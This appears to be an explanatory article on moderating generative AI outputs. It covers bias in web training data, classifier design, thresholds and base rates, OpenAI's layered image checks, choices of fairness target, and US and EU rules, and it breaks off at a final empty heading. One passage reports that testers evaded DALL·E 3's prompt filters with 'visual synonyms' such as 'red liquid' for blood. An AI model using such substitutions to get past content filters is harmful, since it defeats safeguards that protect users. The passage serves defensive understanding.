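# How developers moderate the outputs of generative AI, and why bias from training data remains

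## What generative models learn from web data, and where developers can step in

Generative AI systems produce new text, images, audio or video in response to a request, called a prompt. Text systems run on large language models, and image systems run on models trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images. Developers moderate both by writing rules about what a system may produce, such as bans on graphic gore and incitement to violence, and by building checks that block outputs that break those rules.

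Bias can be impossible to detect in a single output. A picture of a male chief executive breaks no rule, but if nearly every picture of a chief executive shows a man, the system is skewed. Much of that skew comes from the web data used to train the model.

### Sampling from a learned distribution

*Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model as a probability distribution over sequences of words. In practice, the model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next word. During training, a program runs the model over real text, mostly from the web, and adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its calculations) so that the words that actually came next get a higher probability. If this goes well, the model's probabilities end up close to the frequencies in its data. To answer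 a prompt, the system draws one word at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Image generators typically start from random noise and gradually turn it into a picture that fits the prompt, so they also give a different result each time.

Suppose that after "The nurse picked up" the training text continues with "her" nine times as often as with "his". A model that has matched its data gives the two words odds of nine to one, so a thousand requests return about 900 female nurses. Developers can also change how the model draws words, using a setting called temperature (τ). Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, give the usual formula, in which the chance of drawing a word is proportional to exp(z/τ), where z is the model's score for that word. At τ = 1 the odds stay at nine to one. At τ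 = 0.5, with the same data and weights, the odds are squared to 81 to one, and a thousand requests return about 988 women and 12 men.

A model's output distribution is the spread of its answers to one repeated request, and outsiders can see it only by asking many times. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) asked four language models for a profile of a worker in each of 41 US occupations. They asked 10,000 times per occupation (1,000 for the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.1), each time in a new conversation so that no answer could balance an earlier one. The prompt left gender and ethnicity open. The 1.5 million answers varied much less than real workforces do. Within each occupation, the models mostly gave one gender, and almost all housekeepers were Hispanic. Overall, compared with US labour statistics, White workers were underrepresented by 31 percentage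 points and Black workers by 9, while Hispanic workers were overrepresented by 17 points and Asian workers by 12.

### What audits of web data have found

Web-scale training data is text or captioned images that developers collect from the web, usually hundreds of millions of items or more. Much of it comes from Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. Nobody can read that much material, so auditors run classifiers over it and count the results.

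The most thorough count for images covers LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million images with their online captions. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used a detector to draw a box around every person, then dropped the tiny boxes, leaving about 200 million. Three vision-language models labelled a sample of the boxes by perceived gender and ethnicity. The researchers kept the labels on which the models agreed (for one rare category, two out of three sufficed) and used them to train classifiers, which then labelled all the boxes. About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. About 28% show people whom the classifier labels White, roughly four times the share of the next largest group, Black people. More than half the boxes show no usable sign of ethnicity.

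These labels are noisy, and they record appearance rather than identity. But on a test set, the ethnicity classifier agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, so the broad proportions are probably accurate.

Captions can associate some groups with crime more than others, which a count of the people in each group doesn't show. Girrbach and colleagues selected every image whose caption contained one of 63 crime-related words and compared the people in those images with the dataset as a whole. Men's share was 57% higher in those images, and Black people's was 51% higher. The share of people who looked Middle Eastern was 206% higher, or about three times their share of the whole dataset, while the White and East Asian shares were each 22% lower. A model that learns from these image-caption pairs also learns the association.

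Text collections have the same two problems, thin coverage of some groups and poor material where coverage exists. In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) sorted the 30.9 billion documents of FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large cleaned collections of web text, by the world region each web address pointed to. Coverage varied more than a hundredfold between regions. The gap is wider between individual languages in individual countries, with 1.33 billion documents for British English and 546 for Chichewa in Malawi. Web addresses are a crude guide, and the researchers could not place three-quarters of the documents, but no plausible error would explain a gap this large.

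In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 text collections for African American Language, the rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak. It was the classifier's most likely label for 0.07% of the documents in C4, a widely used collection, and for 0.007% in another, RedPajama. These figures may be too high, because many of the documents the classifier picked out were lists of search terms or rappers' names. Three native speakers then read about a thousand of the C4 texts. Deas and colleagues conclude that over a quarter of the African American Language in C4 may be unfit for a model to imitate and may reinforce stereotypes. That fraction is uncertain, because the three readers barely agreed on which texts were stereotyped or inappropriate.

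The skew is plainest in how the data links gender to work. Dolma is the openly published training text of OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI. For *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) sampled 100,000 Dolma documents for each of 220 occupations and counted the gendered words that appeared in the same sentence as the job title. Only 28 occupations leaned female, with homemaker the highest at 85%.

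The clearest evidence on sexualised content comes from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset collected from users of an image generator rather than scraped from the web. It contains the prompts people typed, the resulting images, and which image each person preferred. Developers use such rankings to train image models further. *Is What You Ask For What You Get?* (2024) reports child sexual abuse material, pornography and hyper-sexualised images of women and girls in the dataset, and its creators took it offline. Some of those images came from prompts that asked for nothing sexual, such as "An asian woman". A generator had therefore already learned to associate such prompts with sexualised images, and training on the rankings could have reinforced that association in the next model.

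Models also train on a filtered selection of the web. LAION, for instance, publishes subsets containing only images that a scoring model rates highly for visual appeal. According to *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), filtering with this model tends to keep images whose captions mention women and drop those whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people.

### How much of the skew reaches the outputs

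Girrbach and colleagues tested whether models copy these proportions for gender. For each of a list of social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they computed the share of women among the LAION-400M images with that word in the caption. They then had two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion make 100 pictures per category and computed the same share. A linear fit to the shares in the training data accounted for about 64% of the variation between categories in the generated pictures. (Both versions were trained on subsets of LAION-5B, a larger relative of LAION-400M, so the fit might be closer with the exact data.) The rest of the variation could come from indirect associations, or from the model exaggerating what it learned. The test was inconclusive for ethnicity because too few categories appeared alongside people who were not White.

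Text models reflect the gender balance of their training data when freshly trained, but less closely after further training. Thaler and colleagues found that the raw OLMo model reproduced the male lean of Dolma and slightly amplified it. After further training on example conversations and human-style preferences, the same model over-represented women in most occupations. Gadhia and colleagues ran a similar test on OLMo 3, a later generation, by asking for short life stories of people in 15 occupations. Each stage of further training made female characters more likely, until their odds were 3.14 times those in the raw model. Word counts would not have predicted this shift, since the example conversations contained only 7.7% more female than male words, and their mentions of most of the 15 occupations leaned male.

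Post-training raised the number of women nearly everywhere, but the stereotypes remained, with the jobs that the raw model associated with men still the most male. Van der Linden and colleagues also measured a shortage of White workers, which is hard to explain as copying from a web where White faces dominate. Outputs carry the data's associations, but further training can shift the overall proportions a lot, sometimes past the real-world figure.

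### Bias and its two kinds of harm

These percentages can be judged biased only against a target, and people disagree about what the target should be. For 42% men and 35% women, it might be the makeup of the real workforce, equal numbers, or something else. From here on, "bias" means a systematic skew, relative to a stated target, in how groups of people are shown, described or treated. In *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2024) define bias more narrowly, tying unequal treatment to historical and structural differences in power. They acknowledge that the term is subjective and depends on values.

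Gallegos and colleagues divide the resulting harms into two kinds. Representational harms come from how a group is portrayed, and include slurs, stereotypes, erasure, and treating one group as the norm. These can contribute to allocational harms, in which resources or opportunities are distributed unfairly, as when a model that screens job applications prefers one group's CVs.

Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, found that nearly 1.4 million online images and videos show women as younger than men across occupations, although US census data show no systematic age difference in the workforce. According to Nature Asia's summary of the study, the researchers also had ChatGPT write 40,000 CVs for 54 occupations under male and female names. ChatGPT made the women 1.6 years younger on average, distorting how women are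 portrayed. When asked to grade the CVs, it also rated older men more highly than women, which could lose a candidate the job in a real hiring process.

### Blocking an output and correcting a skew

No human or automatic reviewer could detect an age gap of 1.6 years from a single CV. Stanford University (2025) reports that the researchers criticise companies for relying too much on simplistic filtering.

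*Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (Hao, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), a framework from Google, separates two goals that people often conflate, safety and fairness. It measures safety with a safe rate, which is one minus the share of generated images that are harmful. Its leading example for fairness is an underspecified prompt, meaning one that leaves traits like gender and ethnicity open. If "CEO" returns a thousand inoffensive portraits of men, the safe rate is 100%, but the system still fails on fairness. The safe rate adds up judgments of single images, while the unfairness in this example is a property of the whole distribution of outputs. A set of portraits can also be well balanced but contain harmful images, for instance if one in fifty is gory.

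Developers have tended to put blocking illegal content ahead of making outputs fair, because it is far easier to settle what is illegal than what is fair, as the researcher Anna Sotnikova points out in *The myth of neutrality in Generative AI*, an article from the Swiss technical university EPFL. The article gives an example from 2024, when a request for an American child with a toy typically produced a happy, well-dressed child, and a request for an Iraqi child with a toy produced a boy with a broken one in a devastated setting. Rules about forbidden content would not catch this bias, since neither picture is forbidden and some real photographs look like each of them.

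### Where developers can intervene

Hao and colleagues list three kinds of moderation: work on the training data, controls inside the model, and filters on inputs and outputs. Counting input and output filters separately gives four places where developers can step in, in the order that a system is built and run.

1. The training data. Before the model learns anything, developers can remove items, add new ones, or make some count for more than others.
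2. The model's weights. After the first round of training, developers can train the model further, usually on examples of good answers or on judgements about which of two answers is better.
3. The prompt. Most chat systems place hidden standing instructions ahead of the user's words, and some rewrite the user's request before the model runs. A filter can also refuse a request outright.
4. The finished output. A separate classifier reads the text or looks at the image, then lets it through or blocks it.

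A little notation shows how these differ. Write P(y | x, θ) for the probability of output y, given the prompt x and the weights θ. Work on the data and further training both change θ, and so change the odds for every prompt at once. Rewriting a prompt leaves θ alone and swaps x for a different request, with different odds. An output filter changes neither, and only discards some of the y's after the draw. (Gallegos and colleagues also describe methods that adjust the draw itself, as temperature does.)

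Changing a model's training data or weights can require new data, expensive filtering or slow retraining, as Hao and colleagues note, whereas a developer can quickly add a filter to a trained model. Sotnikova adds that removing bias from training data may also remove useful knowledge. The quicker, cheaper tools therefore act only after training has shaped what the model is likely to produce. How much bias can a developer reduce at each of these four points, and what does each leave unchanged?

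## How developers filter outputs, step by step

Most output filters are machine-learning models. To build one, developers write down what they forbid, collect and label examples, and train a model on them. They then decide how high a score counts as a violation and what the system should do when it finds one.

### Writing the policy

A filter's content policy is a list of harm categories, each with a definition. OpenAI offers outside developers a free guardrail model, a model trained to label prompts or outputs as safe or unsafe under such a list. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists the model's 13 categories, which fall into six areas.

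| Area | Categories | What the model checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | Harassing language; the same with violence or serious harm | Text |
| Hate | Hateful content; the same with violence or serious harm | Text |
| Illicit acts | Advice on committing them; the same with violence or getting a weapon | Text |
| Self-harm | Promoting or depicting it; stating an intent to do it; instructions | Text and images |
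| Sexual content | Content meant to arouse, or promoting sexual services; sexual content involving minors | Text and images for the first, text only for the second |
| Violence | Depictions of death, violence or injury; the same in graphic detail | Text and images |

The definitions settle many borderline cases. Sex education does not count as sexual content. Content counts as hate only if it targets people for their race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability or caste, so abuse of chess players (OpenAI's example) counts as harassment. The model does not check images for hate, so a developer who relied on it alone would probably miss a racist caricature.

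Developers also extend their policies after seeing how people use a system. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes a trial of DALL·E 3, an image generator built into ChatGPT, with a small group of early users. In more than 100,000 requests, OpenAI found about 3,500 images of public figures. The generator sometimes produced such images even when the user hadn't named the person. OpenAI responded by adding new refusals, blocking more names, and using an output classifier to check finished images for public figures.

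### Collecting and labelling examples

The next step is to find examples of each category. Violations are rare in ordinary use, so a random sample of outputs contains very few. For its guardrail model, OpenAI starts with real-world data from which identifying details have been removed. It then uses active learning, where the current model is used to help pick the examples most worth labelling, often those with the least certain classifications. Expert annotators label examples, and OpenAI writes artificial ones where it needs more.

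Hateful text in the training data mentions some groups so often that a classifier can learn to flag any text that mentions them, whatever it says about them. OpenAI wrote some of the artificial examples to address this. It filled templates such as "[subject] is selfish" with different subjects, labeling the sentence hateful with "Latino" and safe with "black blanket", so that the classifier has to learn more than to treat "black" or "selfish" as a bad sign.

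A classifier's recall is the share of violating items it catches, and its precision is the share of its flags that are correct. A developer can usually raise one by lowering the other, so OpenAI reports a score that averages precision over all levels of recall, with 1 as the maximum. Adding 69,000 of the template sentences raised an earlier version's score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. The current model scores 0.950 on sexual content, 0.790 on hate, and 0.637 on threatening harassment, its weakest category. These scores depend partly on how common each kind of content is in the test data, so the ranking is only approximate. The test data dates from September 2024 or earlier.

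### An image classifier built in 2023

OpenAI's account of DALL·E 3 describes in unusual detail how much of the work is labeling images. To build a classifier for what it called "racy" images, those with nudity or sexual content, the company started with CLIP, a model that turns a picture into a list of numbers describing its content. It left CLIP's weights unchanged and trained a small second model to turn those numbers into a safety score. This second model needed a large set of labeled images.

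At first OpenAI ran a text moderation tool over users' prompts and gave each image the same label as its prompt. But a prompt flagged as unsafe could still produce a harmless image, so the classifier learned from many harmless images labelled "unsafe".

Checking every image by hand would have taken too long, so OpenAI used a Microsoft image-recognition service to clean the labels. The service gives each image a confidence score for raciness and a yes-or-no classification, but OpenAI found the classification unreliable and used only the score. It ranked the images by score within each label, had people check an evenly spread sample of 1,024, and used the results to choose the score at which to relabel the rest of the much larger dataset. Because DALL·E 3's classifier learned partly from another company's classifier, it may have picked up errors that the sample did not reveal.

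The classifier also missed pictures in which only a small area was offensive, so OpenAI made artificial training images. It took 100,000 harmless images and 100,000 racy ones, choosing those that an existing classifier was confident about. In each harmless image, it replaced a region covering 20% of the area with a racy picture. From these images alone, the classifier could have learned to spot the edges of a pasted rectangle. OpenAI therefore made a second copy of each harmless image, with another harmless picture pasted into the same region, and labelled it safe, so that the two copies differed only in the content of the patch.

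The classifier had scored only a square from the centre of each image, which leaves out the sides of a wide image. In the last change, OpenAI had it score three squares (left, centre and right, or top, centre and bottom) and keep the highest score.

The table below shows the classifier's false-alarm and detection rates as these changes were added cumulatively. The false-alarm rate comes from a test set called eval1. The first detection rate comes from a set called alpha, which appears to draw on the early user trial. The last column comes from 64 difficult images, many with small offensive regions.

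| Version | False alarms (eval1) | Racy images caught (alpha) | Difficult images caught, of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 22.3% | 73.5% | 1 |
| Better training settings | 16.9% | 83.0% | 7 |
| Cleaned labels | 9.6% | 89.8% | 24 |
| More cleaned data | 10.6% | 92.5% | 31 |
| Cut-and-paste images | 10.4% | 92.5% | 41 |
| Three squares per image | 10.4% | 93.9% | 50 |

Cleaning the labels reduced false alarms the most and also raised detection, and it is rare for one change to improve both. The cut-and-paste images helped only with the difficult set. The last row probably makes the three-square method look better than it is. Taking the highest of three scores can only add flags, so the unchanged false-alarm rate suggests that the eval1 images were square, which would make the three squares identical. On wide images, the method presumably causes some extra false alarms that these figures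 do not include.

### Setting a threshold

A classifier gives each output a score, and the developer chooses the threshold, the score above which an output counts as a violation. A lower threshold catches more violations but also blocks more harmless outputs. OpenAI's guardrail model returns a yes-or-no flag and a score for each category, so developers who find the flags too strict or too lax can set their own thresholds.

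Suppose a system produces 1,000,000 outputs, of which 1%, or 10,000, violate the policy. Its filter catches 94% of the violations and wrongly flags 2% of everything else. The filter stops 9,400 violating outputs and misses 600. It also blocks 19,800 of the 990,000 harmless outputs, so only about 32% of the outputs it blocks violate the policy.

In terms of the acceptance rate, which is the share of outputs of a given kind that a filter lets through, this filter has a rate of 6% for violating outputs and 98% for harmless ones. Both figures look good. The precision is poor because harmless outputs are so much more common. If p is the share of outputs that violate the policy, r the recall, and f the false-alarm rate, then

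precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p)).

When p is small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless f is also very small. The next table shows the example with one part changed at a time, still with a million outputs.

| Case | Caught | Missed | Harmless outputs blocked | Blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% violate | 9,400 | 600 | 19,800 | 32% |
| 1% violate, higher threshold (r = 85%, f = 0.5%) | 8,500 | 1,500 | 4,950 | 63% |
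| 0.1% violate | 940 | 60 | 19,980 | 4% |
| 22% violate | 206,800 | 13,200 | 15,600 | 93% |

The higher threshold blocks nearly 15,000 fewer harmless outputs but lets through another 900 harmful ones. That trade is probably worthwhile for mildly suggestive pictures but not for bomb-making instructions, which is a reason to set a separate threshold for each category. The bottom row uses roughly the share of violations found when testers deliberately try to get forbidden images. On such a test, 93% of the outputs the filter flags are violations, compared with about a third in ordinary use, so precision measured on a hard test set is a poor estimate of precision in a product.

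These numbers matter more at the scale of current systems. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. At the invented rates in the first row, a filter would miss 2.4 million violations and block 79 million harmless images every week. OpenAI's real rates on everyday requests are surely different, but even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the filter would block almost 4 million harmless images a week.

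A recent tool shows how much precision can improve while recall stays about the same. Platforms find known images of child sexual abuse by comparing digital fingerprints with a database of verified material. A newly generated image has no fingerprint in the database, so platforms need a classifier to find it. OpenAI released one in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that on images uploaded by users the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool and find about as many abusive ones. If the old tool flagged 100 images and 20 were abusive, the new one would flag 52, including 20 abusive ones. Precision would rise from 20% to 38%, and reviewers would have 48 fewer images to check.

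Developers need to know a classifier's error rates to set a sensible threshold, but suppliers of child-safety classifiers had mostly kept those rates private. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) praise OpenAI for publishing the new classifier's error rates in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. They argue that such figures help organisations decide where to set the threshold and when to bring in a human reviewer. The published figures also include recall by race, which shows that a single overall rate can hide large gaps between groups.

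### Choosing what happens next

When a filter flags a request or an output, the developer can block the output, refuse the request before generating anything, generate a different output, pass the case to a person, or act against the user's account.

Refusing a request at the prompt stage saves the computation needed to make an image. But prompts don't reliably predict what the image will show. In the labelling problem described above, alarming prompts produced harmless images. Conversely, testers of early versions of DALL·E 3 got around its prompt checks with what OpenAI calls visual synonyms, innocent words for something that looks the same, such as "red liquid" for blood. OpenAI concluded from this that it needed several layers of checks.

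Regeneration suits people who asked for nothing improper. Early versions of DALL·E 3 sometimes gave suggestive pictures in response to ordinary prompts, especially pictures of women. One such prompt described a person enjoying a picnic in the park. To block the image would punish the user for the generator's habits, so OpenAI did the following:

1. The output classifier flags the picture as racy.
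2. The system sends the same prompt to the generator again, with a special marker attached.
3. The marker changes how the generator works. DALL·E 3 is a diffusion model, the usual kind that turns noise into a picture. With the marker on, the racy-image classifier steers that process away from pictures that it would flag.

In the version that OpenAI launched, the rate of unrequested suggestive images fell to 0.7% on a set of prompts designed to provoke them. This kind of steering goes beyond filtering because it changes what the model is likely to generate on its next attempt.

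The choice of action also affects what happens when a filter fails. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* compares two image generators on T2ISafety, a benchmark of risky prompts. Google's Nano Banana Pro gave safe results 52% of the time, compared with 40% for Seedream 4.5, from the Chinese company ByteDance. Google's system tends to alter a risky prompt and return a milder picture. Seedream tends either to block the request or to let it through unchanged, so when its filter misses a risky prompt, the resulting picture is often highly toxic.

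Human review makes the most sense when mistakes have serious consequences and there are few flags. In the invented example, a reviewer who needed 30 seconds per flag would spend about 243 hours on the 29,200 flags. Developers can reduce this work by using two thresholds, so that outputs with the highest scores are blocked automatically and only those in the middle band go to reviewers. But even high scores can be wrong. When fal, a company that was an early user of OpenAI's child-safety classifier, had reviewers check the classifier's high-confidence flags, they confirmed 72% as previously unknown abuse material. That rate is impressive for such a rare kind of image, but it would be a poor basis for closing accounts or calling the police without human review.

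Developers can also increase penalties for users gradually, for the same reason. Newsroom America reports that when someone tries to find abuse material through ChatGPT, OpenAI now shows a warning that explains the consequences and points to sources of help. It also removes the conversation and pauses the person's access for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, a closed account, or a report to the authorities.

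### OpenAI's image checks in 2026

In March 2025 OpenAI moved image generation into its chat model GPT-4o, as OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes. The new generator was not a diffusion model. It built up a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence, and OpenAI surrounded it with text and image classifiers that it has revised ever since. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), from September, describes a recent version. A request passes through these steps:

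1. A language model compares the request with the policy. If the request breaks it, the system refuses and the image generator never runs.
2. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, checks all the text and images going into the generator. OpenAI trained it to reason about content policies and about what the user intends. It considers the prompt and any uploaded picture together, since a harmless photograph and a harmless-sounding instruction can add up to a malicious edit.
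3. The generator makes the image.
4. The safety reasoning model checks the finished image, and blocks it if it violates the policy.

OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts it had written to produce forbidden images. The system still showed an unsafe image for 1.09% of these prompts with one version of the generator, Sunburst, and for 1.41% with the other, Flare. The rate in everyday use should be much lower because these prompts were adversarial. Images 2.0, released in April 2026, had a rate of 1.64% on the same test, but neither version's improvement over it is statistically significant. Sunburst's results vary considerably by category.

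| Policy category | Safe image generated | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |
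| Other, such as religious figures | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% |
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |

Blocks provide nearly all the protection against sexual content. In most other categories, hostile prompts usually produce acceptable pictures, and the blocks stop the rest. The zero for extremism is weak evidence, because all the percentages in that row would fit a set of just 39 prompts.

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for Images 2.0 shows how much each layer contributes. OpenAI generated 3,112 images from adversarial prompts, and an automated grader judged each one ten times. Its consensus was that 685 images broke the policy. The check on finished images caught 598 of these (87.3%), and the check on prompts alone would have caught 529. Together they caught 658 (96.1%) and missed 27.

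The prompt check, the second layer, caught 60 of the 87 violating images that the image check had missed. That is 69%, compared with the 77% of violating images it caught overall. Cases that are hard for one layer tend to be hard for the other, so a developer can't multiply the two miss rates to predict how many violations will get past both.

Images 2.0 also has a thinking mode, in which the model reasons about the request before it draws. OpenAI trained this version to turn a harmful request into a safe one where possible, and only 6.7% of its images violated the policy, compared with 22.0% in the ordinary mode. The two layers then caught only 87.5% of the violations, probably because the model had already avoided the obvious ones and left the subtle ones. After filtering, 99.2% of outputs were safe in thinking mode and 99.1% in the ordinary mode. A filter's recall can therefore fall without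 the system getting worse, so comparing filters by recall alone is misleading when they check the outputs of different generators.

The graders behind these figures are automated, and a violation that neither the grader nor the safety model detects counts as a safe image. OpenAI also does not report, for either release, the share of harmless images that the checks block. Without that number, nobody outside the company can do the base-rate calculation to work out how many of the blocks in ordinary use are mistakes.

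### What the policy categories cover

Hate is one of the nine categories in OpenAI's image tests, and the filters do well on it. Only 0.36% of the prompts meant to produce hateful images succeeded. But the system cards for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 contain no measure of demographic bias, such as the share of women among pictures of doctors. OpenAI released Images 2.6 in November 2026. The summary of its system card on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page mentions capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and image provenance, which is too general to show whether the card measures bias. The DALL·E 3 card of 2023 did list demographic bias among its evaluations, but the test covered how ChatGPT rewrote people's prompts rather than who appeared in the finished pictures.

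The text categories have the same limit. Under OpenAI's definition, a paragraph that promotes hatred of women is a violation, and the guardrail model can detect it from the text itself. None of the 13 categories covers an imbalance across many outputs, such as a chatbot making nearly every engineer in its stories a man.

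## Choosing a target and measuring bias across many outputs

To find a skew, a developer has to run the same request many times, count who appears, and compare the counts with a target. The target is the shares or the treatment that outputs ought to show. Suppose 100 requests for an image of "a software developer" return 80 men and 20 women. If the target is equal numbers, the generator shows 30 too few women. If the target is to match a workforce in which women hold 20% of the jobs, it shows the right number, and if they hold 10%, it shows twice too many. Generating more images would make the count more precise but wouldn't determine which target to use.

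### Four possible targets

Equal shares is the simplest target because it needs no statistics about the world. The best argument for it is that a prompt that leaves gender open, such as a request for a picture of a surgeon for a school poster, isn't a question about the workforce. A generator that copies the profession's existing gender mix also copies whatever discrimination shaped it. Hao and colleagues lean towards this target. Their framework treats a more even mix as better, and their example of a corrected batch has as many feminine as masculine people.

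But equal shares depend on the choice of groups. OpenAI's test for race, described below, sorts people into seven classes, three of which are East Asian, Indian and Southeast Asian. Equal shares would make those three classes 43% of all the people shown. If OpenAI merged them into a single Asian class, their combined share would be 20%. Equality alone gives no reason to prefer one list of groups over the other. The target also gives absurd results when a prompt has a definite answer, such as a request for a picture of the US Founding Fathers.

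A developer could instead aim for the real make-up of each occupation, as van der Linden and colleagues did when they compared US labour statistics with the workers that four language models invented. There is a good case for accuracy, because people learn what the world is like partly from pictures and stories, and anyone can check the figures. But the figures differ between countries and decades, and a global product has no obvious reason to use American ones. They also reflect past barriers to getting those jobs. And many prompts, such as "a happy person", don't name an occupation, so there is no figure to use.

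A third option is to match the local population. OpenAI has said that its long-term goal is for its image generator to make pictures more localised to each user when prompts are underspecified. A single worldwide mix would look foreign almost everywhere, so a teacher in Nairobi who asks for "a family at dinner" would probably be better served by a picture of a Kenyan family than by one drawn from that mix. But the user's location is a poor guide to the subject of the picture, since a designer in Oslo may be making a leaflet for Nairobi. Minorities would also remain rare in pictures wherever they are rare in the population, and complaints about that rarity started much of this work.

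The target with the widest appeal is the user's intent. Hao and colleagues point out that, unlike a classification task with one right answer, a prompt can have an enormous range of proper results that respect this intent. If the user asked for a female CEO, or for Vikings, intent overrides any statistic. Intent is much less helpful for "a CEO", where the user may have had nobody in particular in mind. The system then has to infer what the user wants, and if it does so from web data, its estimate will reproduce the skew in that data.

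A developer therefore doesn't have to choose among the four targets for every prompt. The developer can follow intent where the prompt makes it clear, but still has to pick one of the other three targets for the remaining prompts.

### The view that correction distorts reality

Some critics reject adjusting outputs towards a target at all. President Trump's Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), lists "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" among the ways ideology can make AI unreliable. Its first example is a model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in images. The order attributes this to training that put diversity ahead of accuracy.

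The objection is strong because a developer who changes who appears in an image without telling the user replaces evidence about the world with a preference. If the user asked for historical information, the result is false.

The order's argument is weaker where it assumes that unadjusted outputs would show the world as it is. Guilbeault and colleagues found that online images make women look younger than men in the same occupations, although census data show no such gap. A model that copied those images would be wrong about women's ages, so correcting it would make it more accurate. The shortage of White workers in the study by van der Linden and colleagues partly supports both sides. It shows that outputs are not a neutral record of the workforce, but it may come from adjustments that developers made during further training, the kind of distortion the order is directed against.

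Much of the disagreement is about whether a user who requests a picture of "a CEO" wants information about who holds that job. If so, the real make-up of the occupation is the natural target, and showing equal numbers of men and women would mislead. If the user just wants a plausible picture, a woman is as truthful an answer as a man, and developers can't decide how often each should appear on the basis of accuracy.

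### What US and EU rules require

The order allows US federal agencies to buy only language models that comply with two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into outputs unless the user asked for them or can readily see them. Vendors can satisfy the neutrality principle through disclosure, for example by showing the agency the model's hidden standing instructions or its evaluation results. If an agency cancels a contract because a vendor broke the terms and failed to fix the problem, the vendor pays for removing the model.

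These rules apply only to government purchases. They define a language model as one that produces text, even though the order's leading example is about pictures. Russell Vought (2025), the director of the White House budget office, told agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* to apply the guidance to image and voice tools "where practicable". Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memo lapses in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

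Every vendor must supply basic documents, such as an acceptable use policy and a summary of the model's training and risks. An agency that wants more can ask for the vendor's bias tests and methods, the types of output that its filters restrict, and any changes it made to comply with another government's regulations. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves. A vendor that tests its own model usually chooses the target, and a favourable target can make a skewed model look neutral.

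The government has since written the order into contracts. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the Pentagon issued templates for buyers in October 2026 and told them that compliance is mandatory. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the civilian government, used different wording in its new clause, which took effect on 19 October. According to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and no longer bans partisan or ideological judgments. It calls for "reasonable efforts" by contractors to make models answer factually. The government can still test a model for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and contractors have seven days to report a material change that makes outputs more biased. A contractor and an agency with different targets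 could disagree about whether such a change had happened.

The EU AI Act's *Article 10* requires developers of high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to examine their training data for biases that could endanger people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination. They must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate those biases. The data must also be "sufficiently representative" and take account of the geographical setting in which people will use the system. This resembles the local-population target, but it applies to the data and doesn't set shares for the system's outputs.

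None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but a July amendment postponed them. According to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to those embedded in products. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, confirms the 2027 date.

An ordinary image generator or chatbot is usually not a high-risk system, so Article 10 would not oblige its developer to look for bias. Measuring bias by ethnicity or religion may require data on people's ethnicity or religion, which European privacy law mostly forbids companies to process. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lets developers of any AI system process such data to detect and correct serious bias, if synthetic or anonymised data is not enough. They must protect the data and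 delete it once they have corrected the bias. The amendment explicitly creates no obligation to do this work.

A company selling the same hiring tool in the EU and the US might rebalance its training data to comply with Article 10, so that the tool stops favouring men. A US agency could then ask the company to disclose that change as one made for a foreign regulator, and might decide that it encodes an ideological judgment. The two sets of rules don't flatly contradict each other, since the European rules don't require equal shares and the American rules encourage bias tests. But Article 10 covers harmful skew whatever its cause, while the neutrality principle concerns what developers do on purpose.

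### Group shares and entropy

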